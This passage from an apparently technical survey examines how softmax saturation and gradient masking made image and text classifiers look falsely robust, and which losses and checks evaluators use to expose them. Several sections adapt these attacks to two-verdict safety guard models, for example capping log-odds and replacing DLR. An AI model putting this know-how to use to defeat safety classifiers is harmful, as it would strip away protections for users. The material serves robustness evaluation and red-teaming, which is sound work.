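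In the clearest test, Carlini and Wagner varied only the temperature, training MNIST networks at values from 1 to 100 and running both attacks on them. The older attack again became much less successful as the temperature rose. With the new attack, the correlation between temperature and the average distance to an adversarial example was −0.05, or practically zero. A higher temperature made adversarial examples harder for the older attack to find, but did not move them further from the original images.

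They confirmed this without using the distilled network's gradients. They made adversarial examples on an ordinary network, raising the wrong class's logit well above the others, and tested them on a distilled network. The distilled network misclassified practically all of them once that gap reached 40. When they tested the examples on another ordinary network instead, a gap of about 20 was enough.

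Papernot and McDaniel (2017), who helped invent the defence, agreed in *Extending Defensive Distillation* that it had destroyed the gradients some attacks rely on without reducing the model's errors. They proposed a variant that keeps the temperature at 1 throughout and adds a class for suspicious inputs, but they tested it only on MNIST and called the evaluation preliminary.

Defensive distillation also did little to protect text classifiers in *Evaluating Defensive Distillation For Defending Text Processing Neural Networks Against Adversarial Examples* (2019). The attack used gradients only to rank words by importance, so the gradients' exact size hardly mattered.

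### Why following the logits was not enough

Vanishing softmax gradients do not fully explain why defensive distillation looked robust. The original version of the older attack followed the logits, not the softmax output, yet it also failed, for a different reason.

At each step, this attack looks for a pair of pixels whose change would raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the other logits. It gives every other class the same weight, however unlikely that class is. Suppose a change would raise the target's logit by 10 and the least likely class's logit by 15, from −100 to −85, without affecting the others. This would help the attacker, because the least likely class would still have almost no chance of being predicted. But the attack rejects the change because it would raise the sum of the other logits.

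Carlini and Wagner argue that distillation magnifies this flaw by making the logits much larger, but size alone can't explain the failure. Multiplying every logit by 100 would also multiply both quantities the attack compares by 100, so the attack would pick the same pixels. The distilled network's logits must also follow a different pattern, perhaps with more variation among the classes with almost no probability.

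Softmax avoids this flaw because it gives unlikely classes almost no weight. That is why the successful 2016 attack kept softmax and corrected the temperature. The log-odds of a guard model with two verdict tokens also avoid the flaw, because there is only one other class. A score that summed the logits of a whole vocabulary might still have the flaw.

### Straight lines and S-curves

Following probabilities also causes trouble in networks that aren't distilled. For the first 1,000 test images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* measured the target's score along a straight line from the original image to an adversarial version of it. The logit changed almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9, so the probability followed a logistic (sigmoid) curve.

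The toy guard with log-odds of 20 − 4d behaves the same way, but its linearity was assumed, while this result was measured. The measurement covers only image classifiers and paths already known to end in an error. A correlation of 0.9 is also consistent with some curvature, and text has no equally smooth path from one prompt to another.

For a loss called f1, the paper reports an average gradient of about 2⁻²⁰, or one millionth, near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. The label f1 appears to be a mistake. The paper defines f1 using cross-entropy, −log p(target), which is steep at the original image, where the target's probability is near 0. The paper's explanation fits another loss, f4, which equals 0.5 − p(target) when p(target) is below 0.5 and zero otherwise. Below that threshold, the gradient of f4 is the gradient of p(target) with the sign reversed.

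Such a large difference in slope causes trouble because these attacks minimise both the loss and the size of the change to the image. With f4, the loss needs a weight of about a million to get the search moving. Near the boundary, the same weight is far too large, so the search changes the image more than necessary.

Two of the paper's other losses make a cleaner comparison because they differ only in whether they use probabilities or logits. Both subtract the target class's score from the highest score among the other classes. On an ordinary MNIST network with random targets, the probability version found adversarial examples in 44% to 74% of cases, depending on how the search kept pixel values within their valid range. The logit version found them in every case. Cross-entropy on the target class also succeeded every time, so logits were not the only way to find the errors, but the examples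 it found changed the image more.

### Which class the attack pushes towards

When an attacker divided the logits of a distilled network by the temperature, most attacks worked again, but the fast gradient sign method did not. Carlini and Wagner said they could not explain why.

In *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn*, Katzir and Elovici (2019) trained a network to tell two digits apart. They proved that defensive distillation removes the gradient for moving away from the correct class, but not the gradient for moving towards a chosen wrong one. Even a simple one-step attack can therefore beat the defence if it targets a particular class. The losses −log p(unsafe) and −log p(safe) differ in the same way for a guard that confidently labels a text unsafe.

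Their result doesn't fully match the earlier papers, in which some attacks aimed at a chosen class also had zero gradients. The software may explain the difference because, as with the loss on "safe", the gradient stays nonzero only if the program computes the loss from the logits.

Katzir and Elovici draw a much broader conclusion, that a defence can't block attacks aimed at a chosen class without making the network impossible to train, because attacks and training use the same gradients. This goes too far, because training only needs gradients for the network's weights, whereas an attack needs them for the input pixels. Several defences stopped gradients from reaching the pixels without preventing training.

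### Obfuscated gradients

By 2018, researchers commonly tested new defences with PGD and similar iterative attacks, and many defences appeared to hold. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed that all nine resisted attackers with full access to the model, but offered no mathematical guarantees. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, the paper's term for gradient masking caused by the design of the defence itself. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

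"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" distinguishes three types of obfuscated gradients. Shattered gradients are missing or wrong because the defence includes a step with no useful derivative or because the computation is numerically unstable. Stochastic gradients vary because the defence randomly alters the image or the network each time. Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long computations, such as running an image through many rounds of processing before classifying it.

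| Defence | What it does | Type of gradient problem | Accuracy left after the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | Compress the image or rebuild it from clean patches | Shattered, some also stochastic | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Detects unusual images by their distance from neighbours | Shattered | 5% |
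| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off parts of the network at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the size and position of the image at random | Stochastic | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the image towards more typical ones | Vanishing or exploding | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Replaces the image with a similar generated one | Vanishing or exploding | 55% |

The figures are for each defence on its own, without extra training on adversarial examples. The two defences that didn't rely on obfuscated gradients both used such training. They kept 47% and 15% accuracy, and Athalye and colleagues couldn't push accuracy below what the developers had claimed.

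Athalye and colleagues don't trace any of the seven failures to softmax saturation. The name of the third type is misleading here because that type covers gradients that vanish in a long chain of computations, whereas saturation makes them vanish in the last layer. Softmax rounding would come under shattered gradients, since that type includes numerical instability. The only numerical fault the paper describes was in stochastic activation pruning, and it came from dividing by numbers close to 0 when calculating the gradient.

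Reading the logits would not have revealed the weakness of these defences. Thermometer encoding turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, and a slightly brighter pixel gives the same row of digits. The derivative is therefore zero at the start of the network, whatever score the attacker reads at the end. Athalye and colleagues got past this step by running it normally but substituting a smooth approximation when they computed the gradient. For networks that combined the encoding with training on adversarial examples, accuracy under attack fell from the claimed 80% to 30%, below the 47% that such training achieved without the encoding.

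The paper lists five signs that a search is failing:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterative one.
- An attack without access to the model's gradients does better than one with full access.
- An attack that may change the image without limit still doesn't always succeed.
- Random sampling finds errors that the gradient search missed.
- A larger limit on the change doesn't lead to more errors.

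The voting-machine classifiers showed the last sign, because their measured robust accuracy rose when the attacker could change more. Both saturation and other kinds of masking can produce these signs, so they show that there is a problem but not what caused it.

Developers can also misread the signs of gradient masking. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a defence built from several separately trained classifiers. It kept nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by half its full range, which is enough to turn every image the same shade of grey. The defence's developers cited the steady drop in accuracy as evidence against gradient masking. The paper interprets the same results as evidence for it, because accuracy should have fallen much further, and identifies a numerically very unstable calculation in the code as the suspected cause.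 Numerical instability is a broader category than softmax saturation, so this defence may not have failed for the same reason as defensive distillation.

### Logit pairing

A defence can also act on the logits and mask gradients without saturating softmax. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) describes three penalties on a classifier's logits that can be added during training. Adversarial logit pairing penalises differences between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version. Clean logit pairing does the same for two randomly chosen ordinary images, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

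The main claim concerned ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Kannan and colleagues reported that adversarial logit pairing raised accuracy against attackers with full access to 27.9%, from 3.9% with their own version of adversarial training. Their attacks took at most 10 steps. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (*Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, 2018) ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps on a released model and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but replied that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. Engstrom and colleagues therefore showed that the released model was not robust, but they did not directly test the model that scored 27.9%.

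Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested all three versions on several datasets, training some of the models themselves. They varied the size and number of PGD's steps and restarted the search from many random points. On MNIST, the results were:

| Training method | Default PGD, one start | Larger and more steps, one start | The same, 10,000 starts |
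|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing, trained on clean images | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training only | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing provided almost no robustness. Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss around individual images and found many local peaks where a search for an adversarial example can get stuck, so the search succeeded from some starting points and failed from many others. With a single start, an attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs also often failed, leaving logit squeezing with 54.1% accuracy.

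Adversarial logit pairing did better, slightly outperforming adversarial training on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it kept 10.7% accuracy, compared with 7.3% for a model trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. These gains are much smaller than those originally claimed on ImageNet, and Mosbach and colleagues couldn't rule out that a distorted loss surface produced them too.

None of this looks like saturation. Logit squeezing pushes logits towards zero, which keeps softmax away from its flat ends. Mosbach and colleagues found the errors by searching more thoroughly, without changing the usual loss, so the softmax in that loss wasn't the main obstacle. Switching to log-odds can't remove a local peak in a two-class classifier. The loss only rises or only falls as the log-odds increase, so the search can get stuck at the same points on either scale. A tester who checked only for extreme probabilities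 would have found nothing wrong with logit squeezing, even though its measured robust accuracy was 14 times too high.

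## How do evaluators get round vanishing gradients?

When softmax flattens the loss that a search follows, evaluators of image classifiers can switch to a different loss, or check the search's result with a method that doesn't need the classifier's gradient. The replacement losses differ mainly in how they treat the many wrong classes. A guard with two verdicts has only one wrong class, so choosing a loss is much simpler.

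### Replacing the loss

Here z_y is the logit of the correct class, r is the highest logit of any other class, and z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three largest logits in descending order. The search tries to raise the loss. The last two columns give each loss for an image that a three-class network classifies correctly, first with logits of 30, 10 and 0, then with every logit multiplied by ten.

| Loss | Formula | Logits 30, 10, 0 | Logits 300, 100, 0 |
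|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | −log p(correct) | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁸⁷ |
| CW | r − z_y | −20 | −200 |
| Cross-entropy at temperature 10 | −log p(correct), after dividing the logits by 10 | 0.17 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| DLR | (r − z_y) / (z₁ − z₃) | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| MIFPE | −log p(correct), after dividing the logits by z₁ − z₂ | 0.46 | 0.46 |

Multiplying the logits doesn't change any decision, so a search ought to find the same errors in both cases.

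The CW loss, from Carlini and Wagner's 2016 attacks, is the highest incorrect-class logit minus the correct-class logit. It is positive exactly when the classifier makes an error, and it can't saturate because it doesn't use softmax. But it depends only on those two logits, and its value scales with them. Croce and Hein warn that extreme rescaling of the logits could in principle mask its gradient too.

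Dividing the logits by a temperature, which also defeated defensive distillation, keeps all the classes in the calculation, but the divisor is hard to choose. A temperature of 10 works for the first set of logits in the table but leaves the second as flat as the first was before division. Van den Beemt and colleagues adjust the divisor for each image, shrinking the logits only if the largest gap between any two exceeds 20, and then just enough to reduce that gap to 20.

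Adding a constant to all the logits or multiplying them by a positive number doesn't change Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits ratio (DLR). The ratio lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image. Its weakness is that it uses only three logits. A version that targets a chosen class t replaces r with z_t and z₃ with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits.

MIFPE ("Minimize the Impact of Floating-Point Errors") divides all the logits by the current margin, so the rescaled margin is always 1, a value chosen by experiment. It treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient and, unlike CW and DLR, uses every logit.

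### Croce and Hein's tests

The scale of the logits can matter a great deal. In 2020, Croce and Hein tested a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with a method called neural level sets. Almost every component of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD found hardly any errors. Dividing the logits by a constant alone gave a much more accurate result. In a later test in the same paper, an improved PGD with cross-entropy left the network with 79.67% accuracy, barely below its 81.30% on unaltered images. With the DLR loss, accuracy was 41.16%.

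The improved version, Auto-PGD, adjusts its step size automatically, starting large and halving it if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss has stopped improving. Across 43 networks, it left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with CW and 48.53% with DLR, so most of the gain came from abandoning cross-entropy. The main reason to prefer DLR to CW is its worst-case performance. CW left up to 21 points more accuracy than DLR on a single network, while DLR left at most 5 points more than CW.

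Cross-entropy's failures were also concentrated in a few networks. Croce and Hein's largest test covered 49 networks. On nine of them, accuracy was at least ten percentage points higher under the cross-entropy attack than under the DLR attack, and on most of the others the difference was below five points. Some of the difference arose because the DLR attack targeted nine wrong classes in turn, while the cross-entropy attack had no target class.

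That test used AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was lower than the original papers had reported for all but one of the 49 networks. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight.

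The original papers used many different attacks, so these 13 cases are not a count of softmax failures. One network had a published robust accuracy of 31.4%. AutoAttack reduced its accuracy to 0%, but the cross-entropy attack alone left it at 89.48%. The developers had evidently used something stronger than the cross-entropy attack and still overestimated the network's robustness.

### Logits that are too large or too small

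*Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks* (Schwinn, Raab and colleagues, 2021) examines the logits of 19 CIFAR-10 networks trained to resist attacks. For four of them, whose lead developers were Mustafa, Ding, Jin and Pang, ordinary PGD with cross-entropy overstated robust accuracy by more than 7 points compared with stronger attacks. The table gives accuracy under Auto-PGD with each loss. Jitter, the paper's own loss, rescales the logits and adds random noise to the output so that the search tries more wrong classes.

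| Network | Unusual feature | Cross-entropy | CW | DLR | Jitter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mustafa's | Very large logits, high confidence | 19.12% | 0.10% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Ding's | High confidence | 50.13% | 51.07% | 51.29% | 47.85% |
| Jin's | Logits near zero | 52.33% | 47.78% | 21.33% | 7.54% |
| Pang's | Logits near zero | 61.62% | 55.44% | 56.28% | 54.48% |

Only Mustafa's network clearly fits the pattern of saturation. Its logits were very large, and every logit-based loss exposed its weakness. Ding's network was just as confident, averaging about 0.95 compared with 0.67 for the typical network in the study, but CW and DLR did slightly worse on it than cross-entropy. When Croce and Hein tested a network from Ding's team, DLR left 50.26% accuracy without a target class and 41.74% when it targeted nine classes in turn, so the main difficulty there was choosing which wrong class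 to target.

The other two networks showed the opposite of saturation, never giving any class a probability above 0.51. With probabilities so close together, cross-entropy pushes towards all nine wrong classes almost equally. This could explain why CW, which pushes towards only one, did better on Pang's network. It doesn't explain why CW also did badly on Jin's network. Rescaling the logits alone cut that network's accuracy from 52.34% to 18.29%. Schwinn and colleagues suggest that the loss changed too little from step to step. But a small gradient shouldn't stop a sign-based search like this one unless rounding has corrupted the signs, which can't be confirmed from the results.

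One rescaling formula divides the logits by the largest absolute logit and multiplies them by an adjustable constant. Adding 100 to every logit changes the formula's output, although it doesn't change the softmax probabilities or the DLR loss.

Training can also produce small logits on purpose through label smoothing, which replaces a label of 100% for the correct class with a less certain one. In *Guidance Through Surrogate*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2022) combined label smoothing with a fast form of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks and large random starting changes. Without label smoothing, PGD reduced the network's accuracy to 0%. With heavy smoothing, accuracy under the same attack was about 75%. The smoothed labels gave the correct class 25% and each of the other nine about 8.3%, which corresponds to a logit gap of only 1.1. As with logit squeezing, the softmax was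 not saturated. The masking mostly disappeared when they trained the network on ten-step attacks instead.

Probabilities can make a better loss than logits. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) subtract the correct class's probability from the highest probability among the other classes. They report that this probability margin beats CW, DLR and MIFPE as a single attack on the highest-ranked networks of RobustBench, a public leaderboard. They explain the result by noting that the denominator of softmax includes every class, so the search can follow more directions. Such networks are usually only moderately confident, so the result doesn't carry over to saturated ones. The search in *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) can build its losses from either logits or probabilities.

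### Choosing the scale by theory

Yu and colleagues (July 2025) tried to replace MIFPE's margin of 1 with a calculated value, t. They assume that the rounding error in the gradient has a fixed upper limit, so the relative error is smallest where the gradient is largest.

For a search that pushes away from the correct class and hasn't yet succeeded, the important part of the gradient is proportional to (t/Δ)(1 − p₁). Here Δ is the original margin and p₁ is the top class's probability after rescaling. Raising t increases the first factor but shrinks the second, because the classifier becomes more confident. The product peaks at

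t* = Δ · B(B − 1) / (−S)

where B is the sum of exp(t(z_j − z₁)/Δ) over all classes and S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z₁. Both sums contain t, so a program has to solve the equation numerically.

The best scale depends on what the search is doing:

| Phase of the attack | Best value of t |
|---|---|
| Pushing away from the correct class, no error yet | The peak, t* |
| Pushing away from the correct class, after an error | As large as possible without underflow |
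| Pushing towards a chosen class, not reached yet | As large as possible without underflow |
| Pushing towards a chosen class, after reaching it | The peak, t* |

In the second and third phases, t must stay at or above 1. The phases after the attack succeeds have little effect on robust accuracy, since the error already counts.

The resulting loss, T-MIFPE, recalculates t before every step. Yu and colleagues compared it with the other losses on 30 networks, using 100 steps of PGD. On 14 of the 15 CIFAR-10 networks in the main test, robust accuracy was between 0.6 and 3.2 points lower with T-MIFPE than with cross-entropy. On the fifteenth, the neural level sets network, it was 40.12% with T-MIFPE and 79.12% with cross-entropy, but CW (40.07%) and the original MIFPE (40.15%) did about as well as T-MIFPE.

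The new scaling factor added very little. T-MIFPE did not beat MIFPE by more than 0.19 points on any of the 30 networks, and it did slightly worse on both ImageNet networks. Yu and colleagues call the gains modest and point out that both losses already gave results close to AutoAttack's with a fraction of the computation.

Rounding also probably does not explain most of the improvement over cross-entropy. At a confidence of 0.67, which is typical of such networks, 32-bit arithmetic computes the gradient accurately. Rescaling also changes how strongly the search pushes towards each wrong class, which could produce a gain of two or three points without any rounding error. The neural level sets network is much better evidence for the theory because its gradient is mostly zero.

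In December 2026, van den Beemt and colleagues supported the general claim that rounding can make PGD fail, but they didn't test T-MIFPE. They also found networks that resisted PGD for a different reason. These were trained with a squared-error loss, which doesn't involve softmax. As their gradients shrank, the training algorithm, Adam, took steps that were too large, and many of the networks' internal units stopped responding to any image. AutoAttack found many more errors in these networks than PGD did.

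### Checks that don't rely on the gradient

Changing the loss helps only if the old loss caused the vanishing gradients. Evaluators can look for other kinds of gradient masking with gradient-free search. *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) describes two forms. One estimates the gradient from the difference between the scores of two nearby inputs. The other, random search, makes a random change to the input and keeps it if the score of the correct class doesn't rise. Both can work where the gradient is zero, because a large enough change to the input can still change the score.

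Square Attack is a random search that alters square patches of an image. In Croce and Hein's tests, it reduced one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 20.44%, while the best gradient-based attack reduced it only to 32.34%. Athalye and colleagues list this kind of result as one sign that a gradient search is failing. When Square Attack does worse than the gradient search, that is little evidence that the gradient search is working, because Square Attack was weaker on most of the CIFAR-10 networks. In its worst case, it left accuracy about 70 percentage points higher than the best attack did.

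*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks* (2024) describes Square Attack as unaffected by gradient masking. But the attack still needs a score, and rounding can hide small changes in the score too. When the displayed score stays the same, the rule Dashtbani and colleagues describe keeps the change to the input whether or not it helped, so the search moves at random.

Their own defence exploits this dependence on scores by multiplying the logits by a random factor at each query, which changes the confidence but not the label. They report that it improves robustness against Square Attack by up to 80%. The defence doesn't remove any adversarial examples, and they acknowledge that it is ineffective against searches that use only labels. Such a search typically starts from a heavily altered input that the classifier already gets wrong, then moves it back towards the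 original while keeping the wrong label. It works however the scores are distorted, but can need thousands of queries where a score-based search needs dozens.

Evaluators can also test a network with transferred examples, which are adversarial examples made against other networks. Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *Strength in Numbers*, made examples that always fooled both of two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers, and kept them for testing other networks. Because the examples are made in advance, gradient masking in the tested network can't interfere with the search for them. If they cause more errors than a direct attack, the direct attack has failed. Grefenstette and colleagues warn that the results can depend more on how similar the networks are than on true robustness, so a low transfer rate doesn't show that a network is robust.

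Naseer and colleagues attribute this weakness to noise in the transferred examples that is specific to the network that produced them. Their alternative uses a second network without masking to guide a search on the tested network. It can catch masking caused by label smoothing. They say this masking generally passes the standard tests, such as checking that iterative attacks beat one-step attacks.

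### What changes with two classes

With two verdicts, all the usual losses depend on a single number, the log-odds. Suppose a guard correctly labels a text "unsafe" with log-odds of x. CW is then simply −x. The gradient of any of the losses is the gradient of the log-odds multiplied by some number, so they all point in the same direction. They differ only in the size of the gradient:

| Loss | Size of the slope at x = 20 |
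|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, −log p(unsafe) | 0.000000002 |
| Probability margin, p(safe) − p(unsafe) | 0.000000004 |
| MIFPE | 0.013 |
| CW, −x | 1 |

With exact arithmetic, a search that uses only the signs of the gradient would take the same steps with all four losses. Rounding makes the steps differ, and using the logit difference is the simplest way to avoid this problem. With only two classes, there are no other classes to explore, so the probability margin loses the advantages that Xie and colleagues claim for it. For the same reason, there is no benefit in aiming at several wrong classes in turn, the method that revealed that Ding's network was vulnerable.

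Yu and colleagues' formula also reduces to a simple equation, t = 1 + exp(−t), which gives a t of about 1.28 whatever the text's log-odds. This makes the gradient only 3.5% larger than with MIFPE's value of 1.

MIFPE has a further disadvantage with two classes. Dividing by the margin always gives log-odds of 1 for a correct "unsafe" verdict, so the loss is 0.31 whether the original log-odds were 20 or 0.2. The gradient still points the right way, but the loss doesn't change until the verdict flips. Auto-PGD would therefore detect no progress and keep halving its steps, and random search couldn't use the loss at all. An evaluator who uses MIFPE on a guard needs to track the log-odds separately.

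A cap on the logits must also be lower for a guard. With two classes, van den Beemt and colleagues' limit of 20 allows log-odds of 20, above the 16.6 at which 32-bit rounding removes part of the gradient. Their image classifiers had ten classes, so the gap between the top two logits could be much smaller than the largest gap. A cap of 5 would keep a guard's log-odds well below 16.6.

DLR isn't defined for two classes because it needs a third logit. Using the second-largest logit instead would make the loss exactly −1 for every correctly classified text, with no gradient. A guard built from a language model has logits for thousands of other tokens, but if one of those is used as the third logit, an attack can raise the loss without bringing the text any closer to a different verdict. For example, if "unsafe" has a logit of 7, "safe" has 4 and the next token has 1, DLR is −3/6, or −0.5. Lowering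 the third logit to −5 raises the loss to −0.25, although the log-odds are still 3.

This affects AutoAttack as well. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), its DLR attack needs at least four classes. An evaluator who removes it to test a two-class model is left with FAB, Square Attack and the cross-entropy version of Auto-PGD. In Croce and Hein's tests, the DLR attack was the most reliable of the four, never more than 12 points behind the best, while the cross-entropy attack was up to 89 points behind. Replacing DLR with the logit difference, the kind of loss that exposed the voting-machine classifiers, restores a gradient search whose loss doesn't saturate.

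## Does overconfidence also hide the weaknesses of text classifiers?

Extreme confidence can make a text classifier look far more robust than it is, even against attacks that use no gradients. In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) made a classifier overconfident without changing any of its decisions, then ran standard attacks on it. Its measured robust accuracy roughly tripled under three of the four attacks, and almost all the gain disappeared once they corrected the softmax temperature.

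### The same classifier at a different temperature

Raina and colleagues tested DeBERTa, RoBERTa and BERT. These are encoder models, fairly small language models that read a text and output one logit per class instead of writing a reply. The experiments on false robustness use three of the paper's six datasets: Rotten Tomatoes (positive and negative film reviews), a set of tweets expressing six emotions, and AGNews (news articles on four topics).

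The four attacks come from the public library TextAttack and ran with its default settings. BAE, TextFooler and PWWS replace words, while DeepWordBug changes characters. The paper lists DeepWordBug as a white-box attack, but its developers published it as a black-box attack. All four can work using only the classifier's scores.

The simplest way to make a trained classifier overconfident was to divide its logits by a number far below 1. Raina and colleagues found that overconfidence also arose by accident in DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that combines several adversarial examples to choose each update. They traced it to gradient normalisation, which rescales every training gradient to the same length. Gradients usually shrink as a classifier becomes confident, which slows the growth of its logits, and normalisation probably prevents this slowdown. Adding gradient normalisation to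 ordinary training also produced overconfidence.

To check whether the robustness was real, they corrected the temperature during the attack:

1. Take a set of labelled, unaltered texts and find the temperature that makes the classifier's probabilities fit the labels best.
2. Divide the logits by this temperature and run the attack on the rescaled classifier.
3. Give the altered texts to the original classifier and count how many it still gets right.

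Dividing the logits doesn't change the predicted class, so any text that fools the rescaled classifier also fools the original.

The table shows robust accuracy for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes. "PGD training" here means adversarial training that alters the numerical representations of words.

| Classifier | Average confidence | PWWS | PWWS, corrected | DeepWordBug | DeepWordBug, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
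| Ordinary training | 97.1% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
| The same classifier, made overconfident | 99.98% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 65.6% | 21.6% |
| Ordinary training, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 53.0% | 21.4% | 59.1% | 21.1% |
| DDi-AT | 99.97% | 61.1% | 23.1% | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| PGD training | 97.6% | 26.7% | 26.7% | 26.1% | 26.1% |
| PGD training, normalised gradients | 99.96% | 64.5% | 25.2% | 67.0% | 25.7% |

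The second row is the clearest evidence, because that classifier makes exactly the same decisions as the one above it. Every text that fools one fools the other, so the extra 39 points under PWWS can only come from the search failing to find those texts. PGD training without normalised gradients is a useful control. It gave a small gain over ordinary training, and the correction did not reduce that gain.

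The size of the effect varied with the attack and the dataset. Overconfidence raised robust accuracy least under BAE, the weakest attack on the ordinary classifier, from 31.4% to 37.7%. Under PWWS, it raised robust accuracy from 11.8% to 28.9% on the tweets and from 42.3% to 88.2% on AGNews. RoBERTa and BERT behaved much like DeBERTa on the film reviews. For DDi-AT, the paper gives corrected results only for DeBERTa on Rotten Tomatoes, so DDi-AT's apparent robustness of 89.0% on AGNews remains unchecked.

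False robustness can also lead a developer to choose the wrong settings. DDi-AT searches for adversarial examples during training, and Raina and colleagues varied the number of steps in that search. Correction lowered robust accuracy under PWWS from 61.1% to 23.1% with three steps, and from 40.1% to 31.2% with seven. A developer relying on the uncorrected figures would have picked three steps and got the less robust classifier.

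### Why black-box attacks fail too

A word-substitution attack has to choose which words to change. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025) describes TextFooler as ranking the important words and replacing them with similar ones, and PWWS as choosing words by their saliency and the class probability. Importance and saliency both measure how much a word affects the classifier's output, which an attack can estimate by deleting the word and checking how far the probability of the current class falls. The attack then tries replacements, usually keeping those that lower the probability further, until the classifier's decision changes.

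Suppose a guard blocks a text with log-odds of 20. Deleting one word lowers the log-odds to 18, and deleting a different word instead lowers them to 19.5. The first deletion has four times the effect on the log-odds, but in 32-bit precision all three probabilities round to exactly 1, so the attack can't rank the words. At a temperature of 5, the log-odds are 4, 3.6 and 3.9, and the probabilities are 0.982, 0.973 and 0.980, so the attack can rank them.

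The same problem affects the choice of replacements. The attack can then succeed only when a single replacement flips the decision, even if two or three together might easily have flipped it.

Raina and colleagues checked whether overconfidence changed the ranking of words. They ranked the words of each film review with the ordinary classifier and with its overconfident version, then computed the rank correlation between the two. This correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler.

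They attribute this to the low sensitivity of the probabilities, but low sensitivity alone can't explain the TextFooler result. With two classes, softmax preserves the order of the scores at any temperature, so in exact arithmetic TextFooler would rank the words identically and the correlation would be 1. Rounding probably causes the discrepancy by turning small differences into ties. The cause is less clear for PWWS, which combines two quantities computed from probabilities, because temperature can change the resulting word ranking even without rounding.

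### When the classifier is not confident enough

Raina and colleagues also made the classifier underconfident by dividing the logits by a very large number. Its average confidence on the film reviews was 50.00007%. Robust accuracy rose from 20.4% to 25.2% under PWWS attacks and from 20.1% to 32.2% under DeepWordBug attacks.

Rounding can cause trouble similar to saturation here, although the sigmoid is steepest at 0.5 and so isn't saturated. Just above 0.5, neighboring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so a confidence of 50.00007% is only about twelve steps from the decision boundary. The attack still gets a coarse signal.

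The simple temperature correction didn't help. Afterwards, average confidence was 50.00004% and robust accuracy under PWWS was 27.6%, slightly higher than before. Raina and colleagues suggest that the right temperature is harder to find because it must lie between 0 and 1, whereas for an overconfident classifier it can lie anywhere above 1. A bigger obstacle is probably that the average loss hardly changes with the temperature when log-odds are about 0.000003. The correction uses gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and at most 5,000 steps. Starting at 1, plain gradient descent would move the temperature by less than 0.0001, but the temperature needs to fall to roughly one millionth.

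The second method avoids this problem. It attacks a validation set with DeepWordBug at different temperatures and searches, without using gradients, for the temperature that gives the lowest robust accuracy. This lowered the underconfident classifier's robust accuracy to 20.9% under PWWS and 22.0% under DeepWordBug. For overconfident classifiers, it did about as well as the simple correction.

The second method is much slower because it has to run the attack at every temperature it tries. Against a commercial service, it would also send many similar queries, which the provider might notice and block. Raina and colleagues therefore recommend the simple correction as the minimum for any robustness evaluation. They also tried Platt scaling, which adjusts the classes separately, but it was unreliable. It left the overconfident classifier at 37.5% under PWWS, with wide variation between runs.

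Both corrections require logits, or probabilities with enough digits to recover them. When a binary classifier's logits are available, a tester can rank words directly by the change in log-odds, which gives the same order at any temperature.

### Transferred examples catch part of the problem

A tester could try to avoid dealing with temperature by making adversarial examples on an ordinary classifier and running them on the suspect one. Raina and colleagues tested DDi-AT this way on Rotten Tomatoes.

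| Attack | Direct attack on DDi-AT | Examples made on the ordinary classifier | Direct attack, corrected temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 39.2% | 48.9% | 31.8% |
| TextFooler | 56.5% | 52.5% | 18.4% |
| PWWS | 61.1% | 50.0% | 23.1% |
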